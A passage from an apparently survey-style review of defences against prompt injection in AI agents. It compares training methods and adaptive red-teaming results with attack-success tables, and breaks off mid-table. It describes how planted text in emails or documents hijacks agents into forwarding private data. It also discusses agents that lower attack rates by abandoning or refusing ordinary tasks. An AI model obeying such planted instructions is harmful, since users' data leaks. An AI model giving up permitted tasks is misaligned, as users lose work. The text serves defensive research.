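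To build a training example, they took a task with some accompanying text from a public collection and inserted an unrelated instruction from the same collection at the start or end of that text. The preferred response $y^+$ was the original model's answer to the task without the insertion. The rejected response $y^-$ was its answer to the inserted instruction. Let $g(y)$ measure how much more probable training has made a response $y$ to the attacked input $x'$:

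$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') - \log \pi_0(y \mid x'),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(y^+) - g(y^-)\,]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model makes $y^+$ more probable and $y^-$ less probable than they were for the original model.

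The training used 19,157 examples, none of which involved tools, and took only seven hours on eight processors for the larger model. That model lost little general knowledge, with its score on MMLU, a broad exam, falling from 86.3 to 85.9 per cent. The resistance also carried over to tool use. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of fixed attacks on agents, the attack success rate was 0.5 per cent for the larger Meta SecAlign model and 75.1 per cent for the Llama model it came from, according to published figures collected by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *CoER*.

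The resistance did not hold up against an attacker trained to defeat it. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) applied the Meta SecAlign recipe to a newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and tested it with PISmith, which trains an attacking model against a specific target. With ten tries per example, the attacker succeeded on 94.0 per cent of 1,024 examples, compared with 97.9 per cent against the undefended model.

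### Scoring the whole task or each word

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and receives a score at the end. He and colleagues use

$$r = \Phi_u\,(1-\Phi_{\text{adv}}),$$

where $\Phi_u$ is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and $\Phi_{\text{adv}}$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The agent earns the reward only for doing the user's task and not the attacker's. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this gives feedback on the steps the agent actually chose. But a single number for a long run doesn't tell the agent which step was wrong, and an agent that stopped too early gets the same zero as one that forwarded the mail.

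Peng and colleagues argue that preference optimisation has a similar weakness. A hijacked model often completes the user's task and also follows the planted instruction, but the whole response gets one score, so training treats the good and bad parts alike. In one of their examples, the user asks for an explanation of biodiversity, and the planted text contains an instruction to add an extra sentence. The models trained by preference optimisation and by reinforcement learning both wrote a good explanation and then added the sentence.

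Their method, SecOPD, scores every token. The model being trained (the student) answers the attacked input, and a frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) rates each token of that answer while looking at the clean input. The score for token $z_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(z_t \mid \text{clean input},\, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{attacked input},\, z_{<t}).$$

The teacher's input never includes the injection, so it assigns high probability to the words about biodiversity and low probability to the extra sentence. Training therefore keeps the first and suppresses the second.

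| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Success of fixed attacks | Success of trained attacker | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| Meta SecAlign recipe | 28.9% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 61.2% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 90.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning because this version rewarded responses to attacked examples only for not following the injection, so an empty answer would have earned the full reward. Peng and colleagues also trained on clean examples to keep the model close to its original behaviour, but its score on ordinary agent tasks still fell by ten points.

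SecOPD's 9.0 per cent is a large improvement, and Peng and colleagues present it as a challenge to the view that nobody can rely on the model itself for security. They also say they have not solved prompt injection and that stronger attacks may break their model. He and colleagues later tested the released model on 40 agent tasks, using a search that could make up to 248 tries per task. The search hijacked the model on 30 per cent of the tasks, compared with 70 per cent for the undefended model. The 9 and 30 per cent rates are not directly comparable, because SecOPD's own adaptive test used text-only tasks and ten tries, while He and colleagues chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already worked against another model. Still, the 9 per cent is not a general measure of the model's resistance.

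### More attacks do not always give more protection

StruQ and SecAlign train on attacks that people wrote or assembled from templates. Automated red-teaming can supply far more attacks, but *PIPETTE* (He et al.) found that a more successful red team does not necessarily produce a safer model.

PISmith and RL-Hammer are similar tools that train an attacking model by rewarding it when its planted text works. One experiment tested both tools against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used 560 tasks, each of which paired a user's goal with an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

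He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark, using three attacks not used in training. One attack was fixed, and the other two searched for a text that worked, with up to about 250 tries per task. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best.

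| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four cases, the larger collection from the more successful attacker produced the more vulnerable agent. But the sample is only 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The gap in the first row is 19 tasks against 11, and the other gaps are one or two tasks. Even for the first row, a simple test that treats the two samples as independent gives about a 6 per cent chance of a gap that large between equally vulnerable models. The results are good evidence that thousands of extra attacks did not help much, but weaker evidence that they made the agents more vulnerable.

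He and colleagues blame repetition, since an attacking model that is rewarded for every success gains nothing from finding a second trick once the first works. Both tools encourage some variety, but only in the wording, so a model can reuse the same trick by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To check this, they used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, without details such as names and account numbers. They then compressed the descriptions into a dictionary of 32 basic strategies. Another language model graded how fully the dictionary explained attacks from a source that neither tool had seen, with scores rescaled to 0–1. If a tool kept discovering new strategies, this score should have risen as its collection of attacks grew. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, it levelled off near 0.2, and for PISmith it stagnated or fell after the first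 two rounds.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody has compared the grader's scores with human judgement, and the collections differed in size and sampling as well as variety. He and colleagues accept both points and don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

Other experiments give mixed support. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen3-4B on a mixture of fixed attacks and attacks generated by RL-Hammer lowered the average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 33.3 to 19.6 per cent. But the success rate of one family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. RL-Hammer's attacks had also clustered around two templates.

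In *ToolHazard* (2026), training on three attack strategies lowered the success rate of three deliberately omitted ones from 37.2 to 26.9 per cent, so the model learned something more general than the strategies it had seen. Training on all six did only slightly better, which suggests that the variety of strategies is not all that matters.

### Rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues' own red-teaming method pays the attacker for novelty as well as success. Alongside the usual reward, it earns

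$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi_{\text{adv}}\,\bigl(1 - \text{ES}(D, d)\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the planted text, $D$ is the dictionary of strategies found so far, and ES is the score for how fully $D$ explains $d$. A reworded old trick scores close to 1 on ES and so earns almost nothing extra, and a strange text that fails earns nothing. The method rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon stops paying.

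This attacker broke 70.5 per cent of tasks on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than PISmith, and its attacks were also better training data. Training on them with the same two methods as before cut the worst attack success rates to 20.0 and 2.5 per cent on Qwen3-4B, and to 10.0 and 5.0 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B.

PIPETTE also trains the agent to reason, before each action, about whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. The agent gets one reward for making these checks and another for finishing the task safely. A third signal scores individual tokens, as in SecOPD, but here the model's input includes the attack. This signal compares how likely each token is when the model is given a hint to ignore the planted text with how likely it is when the hint is to follow it.

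The next table shows the complete method under the stronger of the two searches.

| Model | Attack success before | With an earlier trained defence | With PIPETTE | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% | 40.2%, 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% | 93.8%, 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | None tested | 10.0% | 50.5%, 49.5% |

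Attack success ranged from 0 to 10 per cent across the three models and both searches. When nobody was attacking, the agents remained about as useful as before. Their usefulness under attack fell somewhat, with Qwen3.6-27B finishing 90 per cent of users' tasks during the stronger search, down from 97.5 per cent.

These are among the best published results for training alone, but the test had limits. The attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and its prompts contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, so it had to adapt by trial and error. The test also had only 40 tasks, so even the best result, no successful attacks, is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 per cent on tasks of this kind. The red team attacked only the original model, so training could not address weaknesses that appeared in the hardened one.

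### Training the attacker and defender together

CoER addresses that last problem by training an attacker and a defender against each other. Both start from Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can plant text at several points in one task and revise it in response to the defender's actions. The defender receives a reward of 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing without being hijacked, and −1 for carrying out the attack. Each side also plays against older versions of its opponent, so that the defender keeps training against attacks it has already learned to resist.

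In a final stage, Zhang and colleagues used the trained attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept the runs in which those models finished the task safely, added some successful runs without an attack, and trained the defender to imitate the resulting 5,760 runs.

On 1,187 test cases, the attack success rate fell from 41.3 to 25.8 per cent after the contest between attacker and defender, and to 0.2 per cent after the imitation stage. The share of tasks finished safely rose from 39.6 to 76.2 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues allowed eight attempts per case, using four trained attackers, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0 per cent of cases.

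All of these attackers came from CoER's own training. Zhang and colleagues also tried an independent attacker, GPT-5.4, on 949 cases from another benchmark, AgentLAB. With at most two attempts per case, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 37.4 per cent of cases against the original model, 15.8 per cent after the contest and 14.1 per cent after the imitation stage.

The imitation stage removed almost all of the remaining successful attacks by CoER's own attackers, but only about a tenth of those by the independent attacker, GPT-5.4. Different goals and test conditions may explain some of this gap, but more likely the defender had learned to resist the kinds of attack its training partners produced. Even an adaptive test can therefore overstate how well a defence works if the attacker comes from the same training process. Overall, CoER still cut GPT-5.4's success by more than half, and the share of tasks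 finished safely under its attacks rose from 37.8 to 77.1 per cent.

### When safety comes from giving up

An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it completes few tasks, which leaves an attacker little to hijack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.4 per cent of the time against Lifelong Defender, which its developers had trained against jailbreaks. But with no attacker present, it finished only 7.6 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 77.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller Meta SecAlign model finished 13.4 per cent. These models had different starting points, so the low completion rates are not entirely due to safety training.

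Comparing a model with the one it was trained from is more informative. A study by He and colleagues found that the smaller Meta SecAlign model completed 29.9 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while the original Llama model completed 40.2 per cent. The larger model's nearly unchanged exam scores would not reveal such a loss, because answering exam questions doesn't require reading untrusted data and acting on it.

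In He and colleagues' first experiment, supervised fine-tuning gave lower attack success than reinforcement learning in every comparison, but it also reduced utility more every time. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2 per cent of ordinary tasks before training on RL-Hammer's attacks, 15.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and 29.9 per cent after reinforcement learning. Some of supervised fine-tuning's apparent security may therefore have come from agents that stopped working whenever they saw a sentence phrased as a command.

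Rewards can encourage this too. Under CoER's scheme, let $s$ be the agent's chance of finishing safely if it carries on and $h$ its chance of being hijacked. Carrying on earns on average

$$s - h - 0.2\,(1-s-h) = 1.2\,s - 0.8\,h - 0.2,$$

while giving up earns −0.2. Giving up therefore pays when $h$ is more than one and a half times $s$. The reward makes sense for a dangerous task, but an agent that overestimates the danger will abandon tasks it could have finished.

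Utility under attack would expose such an agent, but it can also make a hijacked agent look good, since the agent may summarise the mail and also forward it. Under CoER's adaptive attacks, the original Qwen3.5-9B completed the user's task in 61.1 per cent of runs, but did so safely in only 39.6 per cent. In 21.5 per cent of runs it did both the user's task and the attacker's, and a user who looked only at the result might not have noticed.

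Zhang and colleagues therefore report safe completion, the average of $\Phi_u(1-\Phi_{\text{adv}})$ over all runs. An agent scores on a run only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attack, so it gains nothing by quitting or by doing both. Safe completion still needs to be reported with a separate score for ordinary tasks, because an agent might do well in staged attacks but poorly on harmless web pages.

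An average score can hide smaller kinds of damage. SecOPD's score on a set of mathematics problems rose slightly, from 92.7 to 94.3 per cent. Peng and colleagues then examined 46 problems that the original model had solved and the hardened one had not. Only four of the failures were due to mathematical errors. In 20 cases the model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, and in ten it had stopped before completing an answer.

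### From small models to commercial ones

Open models are good for finding out what a training method does because researchers can change the training while keeping the model and tasks the same, and others can check the result. Peng and colleagues released SecOPD, so He and colleagues could test it on new tasks.

The percentages themselves are weak evidence about commercial agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large red-teaming competition that found significant barriers to transferring attacks between open and frontier models. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this: their attacker, trained against a 9-billion-parameter model, hijacked GPT-5.4 in 0.8 per cent of cases. But it had never trained against GPT-5.4, so the low rate doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 would resist an attacker that had.

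Results from small models do not set a reliable upper or lower limit on how vulnerable larger models would be. An attack may fail because the agent is not capable enough to carry it out, which could be why the undefended Llama-3.1-8B was hijacked so much less often than Qwen3.6-27B. But capability is not the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B completed only half of its ordinary tasks and was the most vulnerable of the three. A larger model might generalise better from the same training examples, or it might follow planted instructions more skilfully. PIPETTE, SecOPD and CoER do not show which effect would be stronger, because none of them trained a model with more than 27 billion parameters.

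The GPT-OSS-20B result is the most direct evidence here about a company's own methods. OpenAI trained the model to follow the instruction hierarchy before releasing it, but the stronger search still hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks. The rate could be far lower for OpenAI's commercial agents, because those tasks were chosen to be hard and the agents run on other models with other safeguards. Still, the result shows that a small attacking model with a few hundred tries can hijack a model that a major developer has trained against prompt injection.

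## Google DeepMind's before-and-after test of Gemini

In May 2025, Shi and colleagues published an account of how Google trained a model in Gemini, its commercial family, against prompt injection, attacked the result, and measured how often it still failed. They compared Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduces a model two generations later as Google's strongest, so the 2025 percentages do not describe any current Google flagship. The experiment is still worth studying because the researchers used the same methods of attack on a commercial model before and after the training, and because they kept one tool out of the training to see whether the protection would carry over to it.

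### What the attackers had to achieve

The test resembles the mail example, but the agent also has access to private information about the user. An attacker sends the user an email, and the user asks for a summary. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which covers the same kind of test on earlier models, defines the attack as successful if Gemini sends the private information to the attacker's address, and as failed if Gemini just summarises the email.

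Three automated methods searched for planted texts that would work. In at least one of them, the target model returns a probability that the attack will succeed, and the attacking model uses it to revise its text. This gives Google's attacker an advantage over a stranger who writes to a Gemini user. The stranger sees at most whether the attack worked, but the probability can show that a revision helped even when the attack still failed.

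Each success rate is for the best text that a method found, so a rate of 50 per cent means that the attacker has one text that works in half of conversations.

### How the researchers built the training data

To build the fine-tuning data, Shi and colleagues first generated varied scenarios in which an agent handles a user's request and has access to sensitive information. They then ran the automated attacks on those scenarios and kept the injections that succeeded. They paired each of these with a corrected response that carries out the user's request and ignores the planted text. Fine-tuning on these pairs trained Gemini to imitate good answers, much as in StruQ, except that the attacks came from a search.

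Each step guards against a different problem. If all the scenarios were alike, the model could memorise them. If the collection included attacks that Gemini already resisted, much of the training would repeat what it had already learned. If the corrected response were a refusal, the model would learn to abandon the task.

The training scenarios used an email tool, and the researchers used a calendar tool only in testing. This lets them check whether the model learned a general rule that instructions in retrieved text carry no authority, or only a narrower habit of not sending secrets by email when an email says to. Either would produce good results on email, but only the general rule would protect the calendar.

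Google DeepMind used the same algorithms to generate the training attacks and the test attacks, so even the calendar test used attack methods that Gemini had been trained against.

### The results

The test covered three attack methods and two tools, giving six pairs of before-and-after rates. The table separates the method that did best against the hardened model from the other two.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
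|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack, email | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 | 46% |
| Strongest attack, calendar (held out) | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 | 5% |
| Other two attacks, both tools (average of four) | about 84% | about 26% | about 58 | about 69% |
| All six (average) | 89.4% | 42.1% | about 47 | about 53% |

Shi and colleagues summarise the improvement as a 47 per cent reduction in attack success. The figure is ambiguous, and the six pairs show what it must mean. Let $b_i$ be the rate before training in the $i$-th test and $a_i$ the rate after. The average fall is

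$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(b_i-a_i) \approx 47 \text{ percentage points},$$

while the relative fall in the average rate is

$$1-\frac{\sum a_i}{\sum b_i} \approx 1-\frac{42.1}{89.4} \approx 53 \text{ per cent}.$$

So the 47 is in percentage points. A reader who took it as a relative reduction would think attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded about 47 per cent of the time, when the true average was 42, so the loose wording makes the training look slightly less effective than it was. The average is more misleading than the wording, because it suggests that training roughly halved the danger, which it did not do for the strongest attack on the calendar.

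The fall in the best attack's success rate from 100 to 94.6 per cent is probably not due to chance, since the test used several hundred conversations. But it makes almost no difference to a user, because the attacker's text still works about nineteen times in twenty. The other two attacks did become less successful in the calendar test, so the model had learned something that applied beyond email, though not enough to withstand the best attack.

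This matters for products because a general-purpose agent may connect to hundreds of tools, and any tool added after training is like the calendar held out of training here. Meta SecAlign's resistance carried over to tools it had never trained with, but that result came from InjecAgent's fixed attacks. The Gemini result suggests that protection can seem to spread to new tools until someone searches for a text that gets through. Because the test held out only one tool, it can't show whether training on twenty tools would have protected a new one.

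Shi and colleagues defend hardening as a way to raise the attacker's costs, but the table gives only modest support for that. If an attacker sends one text to many users and each success is worth the same amount, the fall from 99.8 to 53.6 per cent on email means that the attacker must reach about 1.9 times as many people to earn as much as before. On the calendar, the attacker needs to reach only 6 per cent more. If hardening was a serious deterrent, it must have worked mainly by making an effective text harder to find, which success rates for the best text do not measure.

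### Old attacks and new ones

Shi and colleagues replayed injections they had generated against the earlier, unhardened model on Gemini 2.5, and the success rate fell from 92 to 18 per cent. When the automated attackers instead searched for new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself, the average success rate was 42.1 per cent.

Before training, the attack success rates in the two experiments were almost the same, at 92 and 89.4 per cent. Training cut the rate by four-fifths for replayed attacks but only by about half for fresh attacks, which then succeeded more than twice as often as the replayed ones. Shi and colleagues say that without adaptive tests they would have misjudged how robust the model was. Google DeepMind's own summary, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), warns that defences tested only on static attacks offer "a false sense of security".

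A developer's collection of attacks doesn't include every possible attack, so a new search can find texts that the collection missed. Replaying the collected attacks is still an honest and sound test. It shows whether earlier attacks still work, which is useful because some attackers will reuse them instead of searching for new ones.

Even the 42.1 per cent figure may make Gemini 2.5 look more resistant to other kinds of attack than it was, because the search used the same algorithms that had supplied the training attacks. CoER's defender was weaker against an independent attacker, but it is unclear whether Gemini 2.5 was too. The attackers in the test also had access to probabilities, which would make the model look less resistant. An outsider with an unfamiliar method but no such access might have done better or worse.

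### Adding a warning to the prompt

Shi and colleagues also tested defences that don't change the model's parameters. One, called Warning, adds text to the prompt that cautions the model about the untrusted data it is reading. The warning alone held the attack success rate to 10.8 per cent, and combining it with the hardened model lowered the rate to 6.2 per cent.

The combination did better than either defence alone, which supports using training as one layer among several. Training stopped roughly two-fifths of the attacks that got past the warning. But the warning, a short addition to the prompt, seems to have achieved more than the large programme of fine-tuning. Without it, attacks on the hardened model succeeded 42.1 per cent of the time on average across the six tests.

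Shi and colleagues consider the warning hard to use in a product. In the experiment, the researchers know in advance that the user wants a summary, that the email is hostile, and that nothing private should leave the conversation, so they can write a warning to fit. A product's developer has to write one before knowing what users will ask. One user might want the agent to send a passport number to a travel agent, and another might want it to do whatever a colleague's email requests. A warning broad enough to stop the attack could block both requests, while a narrow one would not cover attacks its writer had not imagined. The 6.2 per cent is therefore best read as what the combination can do when the developer knows the task, not as the risk a Gemini user faced in 2025.

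Google put several safeguards around the hardened model in its products, including classifiers that detect injections, requests for the user's confirmation, and what it calls security thought reinforcement, which reminds the model to stick to the user's task. That last measure is similar to the warning, so the hard part seems to be making a reminder general without weakening it.

### Ability, usefulness and what caused the improvement

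Google DeepMind reports that hardening did not significantly affect Gemini's performance on normal tasks. This is plausible because the corrected responses all complete the user's request, so training on them would not teach the model to abandon tasks.

However, tests on normal tasks may miss any damage from this training. In the training data, the instruction inside the retrieved text is always an attack, and the right response is always to ignore it. A model could therefore learn to ignore *every* instruction it finds in a document and still summarise mail and answer exam questions as well as before. The harm would appear when a user wants the agent to follow instructions in a README file or on a checkout page. A test like AgentDyn would be more likely to reveal it.

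It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, because Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 are successive generations that differ in many other ways. One difference is the greater emphasis on reasoning in 2.5, which may itself help against injection, so some of the fall from 89.4 to 42.1 per cent might have happened without adversarial training.

The move from Gemini 1.5 to 2.0 suggests that general progress would not have been enough. *Gemini 2.5* reports that 2.0 models resisted some kinds of injection better than their predecessors. But under TAP, an attack that uses inventive scenarios such as role-playing, success against Gemini 2.0 Flash was 16.2 per cent higher than the already very high rate against Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of Shi and colleagues' main lessons is therefore that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure. So hardening probably accounts for much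 of the later improvement, although the comparison can't show how much.

### Later Gemini models

Outsiders have since tested newer versions of Gemini, with very different results. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a study that attacked agents in simulated environments, reports that indirect attacks succeeded 60.0 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 40.4 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 35.9 per cent against GPT-5.4. The researchers had optimised the attacks against GPT-5.1, but the attacks succeeded more often against Gemini than against GPT-5.1's close relatives. Whatever hardening Gemini 3 Pro had received gave it limited protection against attack texts that outsiders had found.

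Human attackers also succeeded against all 13 frontier models in a public competition (Dziemian, 2026). Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

The newest models look much stronger. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, runs a benchmark called *FrontierBreach* that hides attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. In its results from November 2026, attacks succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest rate among 22 models, and 4.3 per cent against Gemini 4 Argon. The rate for the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash was 22.4 per cent, and its gap with either Gemini 4 model is too large to be luck. Carbon's lead over Argon may be luck, because the margin of error for Carbon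 is 2.2 points, nearly as large as the rate itself.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because PromptArmor generates its attacks from attack chains its staff have found in the real world, whereas Google DeepMind's attackers searched for the most effective text against each version of Gemini. It is fairer to compare Carbon's 2.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5's 18 per cent on old attacks. By that measure Google's models have improved a great deal, though the tasks differ too. Gemini 2.5's rate more than doubled when the attackers searched for new texts, and only a similar search against Carbon could show whether its rate would stay as low.

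## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks much better than new ones, and most defences tested against both show a similar gap. Test results therefore depend heavily on the attacker. Security researchers generally want a defence to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and has the time and money to look for a way past it.

### Why testers assume an informed attacker

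The assumption that the attacker knows the defence goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and the designer may not find out. A hardened language model is in a worse position than a cipher because it has no key. Its developer can keep the training data private, but anyone with an account can send the model texts and watch how it responds.

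In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that research on language models has neglected this principle. They say designers mostly test their defences on fixed collections of published attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence. Image-recognition research had the same problem earlier, and variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

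An attacker can adapt by using knowledge of the defence or by revising the attack after each response, and a test may cover only one of these. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from a document before a model answers questions about it. In its adaptive test, the attacker knew the filter's algorithm and all its settings and prepared a set of poisoned documents to get past it. The attack succeeded in 4.8 per cent of cases on one set of questions and 23.2 per cent on a version with longer documents. An attacker who could also rewrite the documents that failed might do better.

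In Nasr and colleagues' tests of one defence, MELON, revising the attack texts raised the success rate more than adding information about how MELON worked. MELON runs an agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. On an agent built on Llama-3.3-70B, a fixed attack succeeded in 23 per cent of scenarios. An automated search that revised its texts without any information about MELON succeeded in 76 per cent, and one that also used information about how MELON worked succeeded in 95 per cent.

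### Twelve defences, three of them trained

MELON was one of twelve defences in the study. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model, four use a separate detector, and two, including MELON, rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Under adaptive attack, the rate rose above 90 per cent for most of them. PIGuard, a detector, was one of the more resistant, with an attack success rate of 71 per cent.

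The trained defences were StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, which is a defence against jailbreaks. The attacks on StruQ and Circuit Breakers succeeded every time, but in the StruQ test the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase and could see how probable that phrase was. The Meta SecAlign test is more relevant to agents because it used tools and 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The attacker was an automated search that could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario and read its output, but had no access to the model's parameters. The search succeeded in 96 per cent of scenarios, whereas Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

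Nasr and colleagues ran the same search on three other models without any added defence:

| Model | Fixed attack | Search, up to 800 queries | Median queries before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign, trained from Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so the one for GPT-5 Mini understates how hard that model was to attack.

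The first two rows compare a model before and after training. The training cut the fixed attack's success rate by six-sevenths but barely reduced the search's. It also raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, but the queries are sent by an automated program, so 23 more would deter almost nobody. Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to the generation that Google had hardened, yet the search broke it about as quickly as it broke the ordinary Llama model.

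Nasr and colleagues argue that the trained defences failed because of how their developers obtained attacks to train on. In image recognition, they say, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for new attacks at every step, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. The results are therefore strong evidence against training on a ready-made collection of weak attacks, but they don't show that all adversarial training must fail. PIPETTE, which trained on a more varied collection, later did far better, though it was tested against attacks written by a much smaller model.

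### An attacker with six revisions

A search with 800 queries is a demanding test, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more limited attacker. The attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses or what the user will ask for. It plants one text, learns only how many of the users' tasks the text hijacked, and has six rounds to revise it. The main results come from three groups of AgentDojo tasks, which contain 389 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The paper tests ten defences on five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

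None of the ten defences involves retraining the agent's own model, so the study provides little direct evidence about adversarial training. It does show that a fixed test can make a defence look much stronger than it is, even when the attacker is weak. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 per cent of the adaptive ones succeeded. For DataFilter, another filter, the success rate rose from 12.6 per cent for fixed attacks to 33.4 per cent for adaptive ones. The increase was much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard 4.6 per cent of the time.

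Without any defence, the adaptive attacker hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 52.4 per cent of cases, and PIGuard still cut that rate nearly in half. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, depending on the model.

A fixed test can also make a defence look effective when the model itself is resisting the attack. The standard AgentDojo attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any filter attached to that model would have seemed excellent.

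Ma and colleagues also found that attack success depended on how precisely the user specified the task. When the user specified the action and all its details, adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 17.3 per cent of the time. When the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list, the attacks succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time. As in the README problem, planted text doesn't need to look like an intrusion if the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in the document. Three of the defences that restrict the agent's actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11 per cent for every type of task. However, DRIFT reduced the GPT-4o-mini agent's ordinary task completion by 18 percentage points.

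### The result for GPT-5

In June 2026, David Hofer, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich published *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which tests how well automated attacks work on agents without any added defence. They tested the small open models Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 80 AgentDojo task pairs. The attacker knew the agent's tools and prompt format, but against GPT-5 it could only send inputs and read the responses. Each search for an attack text ran four times from different starting points, and the researchers tried every resulting text six times.

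The best search succeeded in 45.2 per cent of tries against Qwen3-4B and 4.7 per cent against GPT-5. The successes against GPT-5 were spread over many tasks, so at least one of the four runs succeeded for 30 per cent of the task pairs. The 4.7 per cent figure is closer to the risk from a single planted text, but the 30 per cent figure matters more when an attacker can try again.

GPT-5 often responded to a planted instruction by asking for more details instead of acting. This stopped the attack, because a planted instruction usually works only if the agent carries it out without further exchange. Hofer and colleagues attribute the model's resistance partly to this behaviour and partly to its size and safety training. They did not compare versions of GPT-5 with and without adversarial training, so the result can't show how much that training contributed.

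The success rate depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. The 4.7 per cent came from a search in which GPT-5 itself wrote the attacks. When the smaller GPT-5 Mini wrote them, with everything else unchanged, the same kind of search succeeded only 0.4 per cent of the time. Someone who had run only the test with GPT-5 Mini would have thought GPT-5 about twelve times as robust as it was against the stronger attacker.

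### How success grows with the number of attempts

A single success rate can't show whether the attacker would have succeeded on more tasks with more attempts. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports success rates for several limits on the number of attempts. Its automated attacker knows the user's request and sees a record of what the agent did after each attempt, but cannot see the model's parameters or hidden reasoning. Damianakis and Psounis tested it on nearly all of AgentDojo's 949 task pairs against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model with no added defence. They compared a broad search, which tries many kinds of attack, with a narrow one, which focuses on variants of one known attack.

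| Attempts allowed per task pair | Broad search | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|
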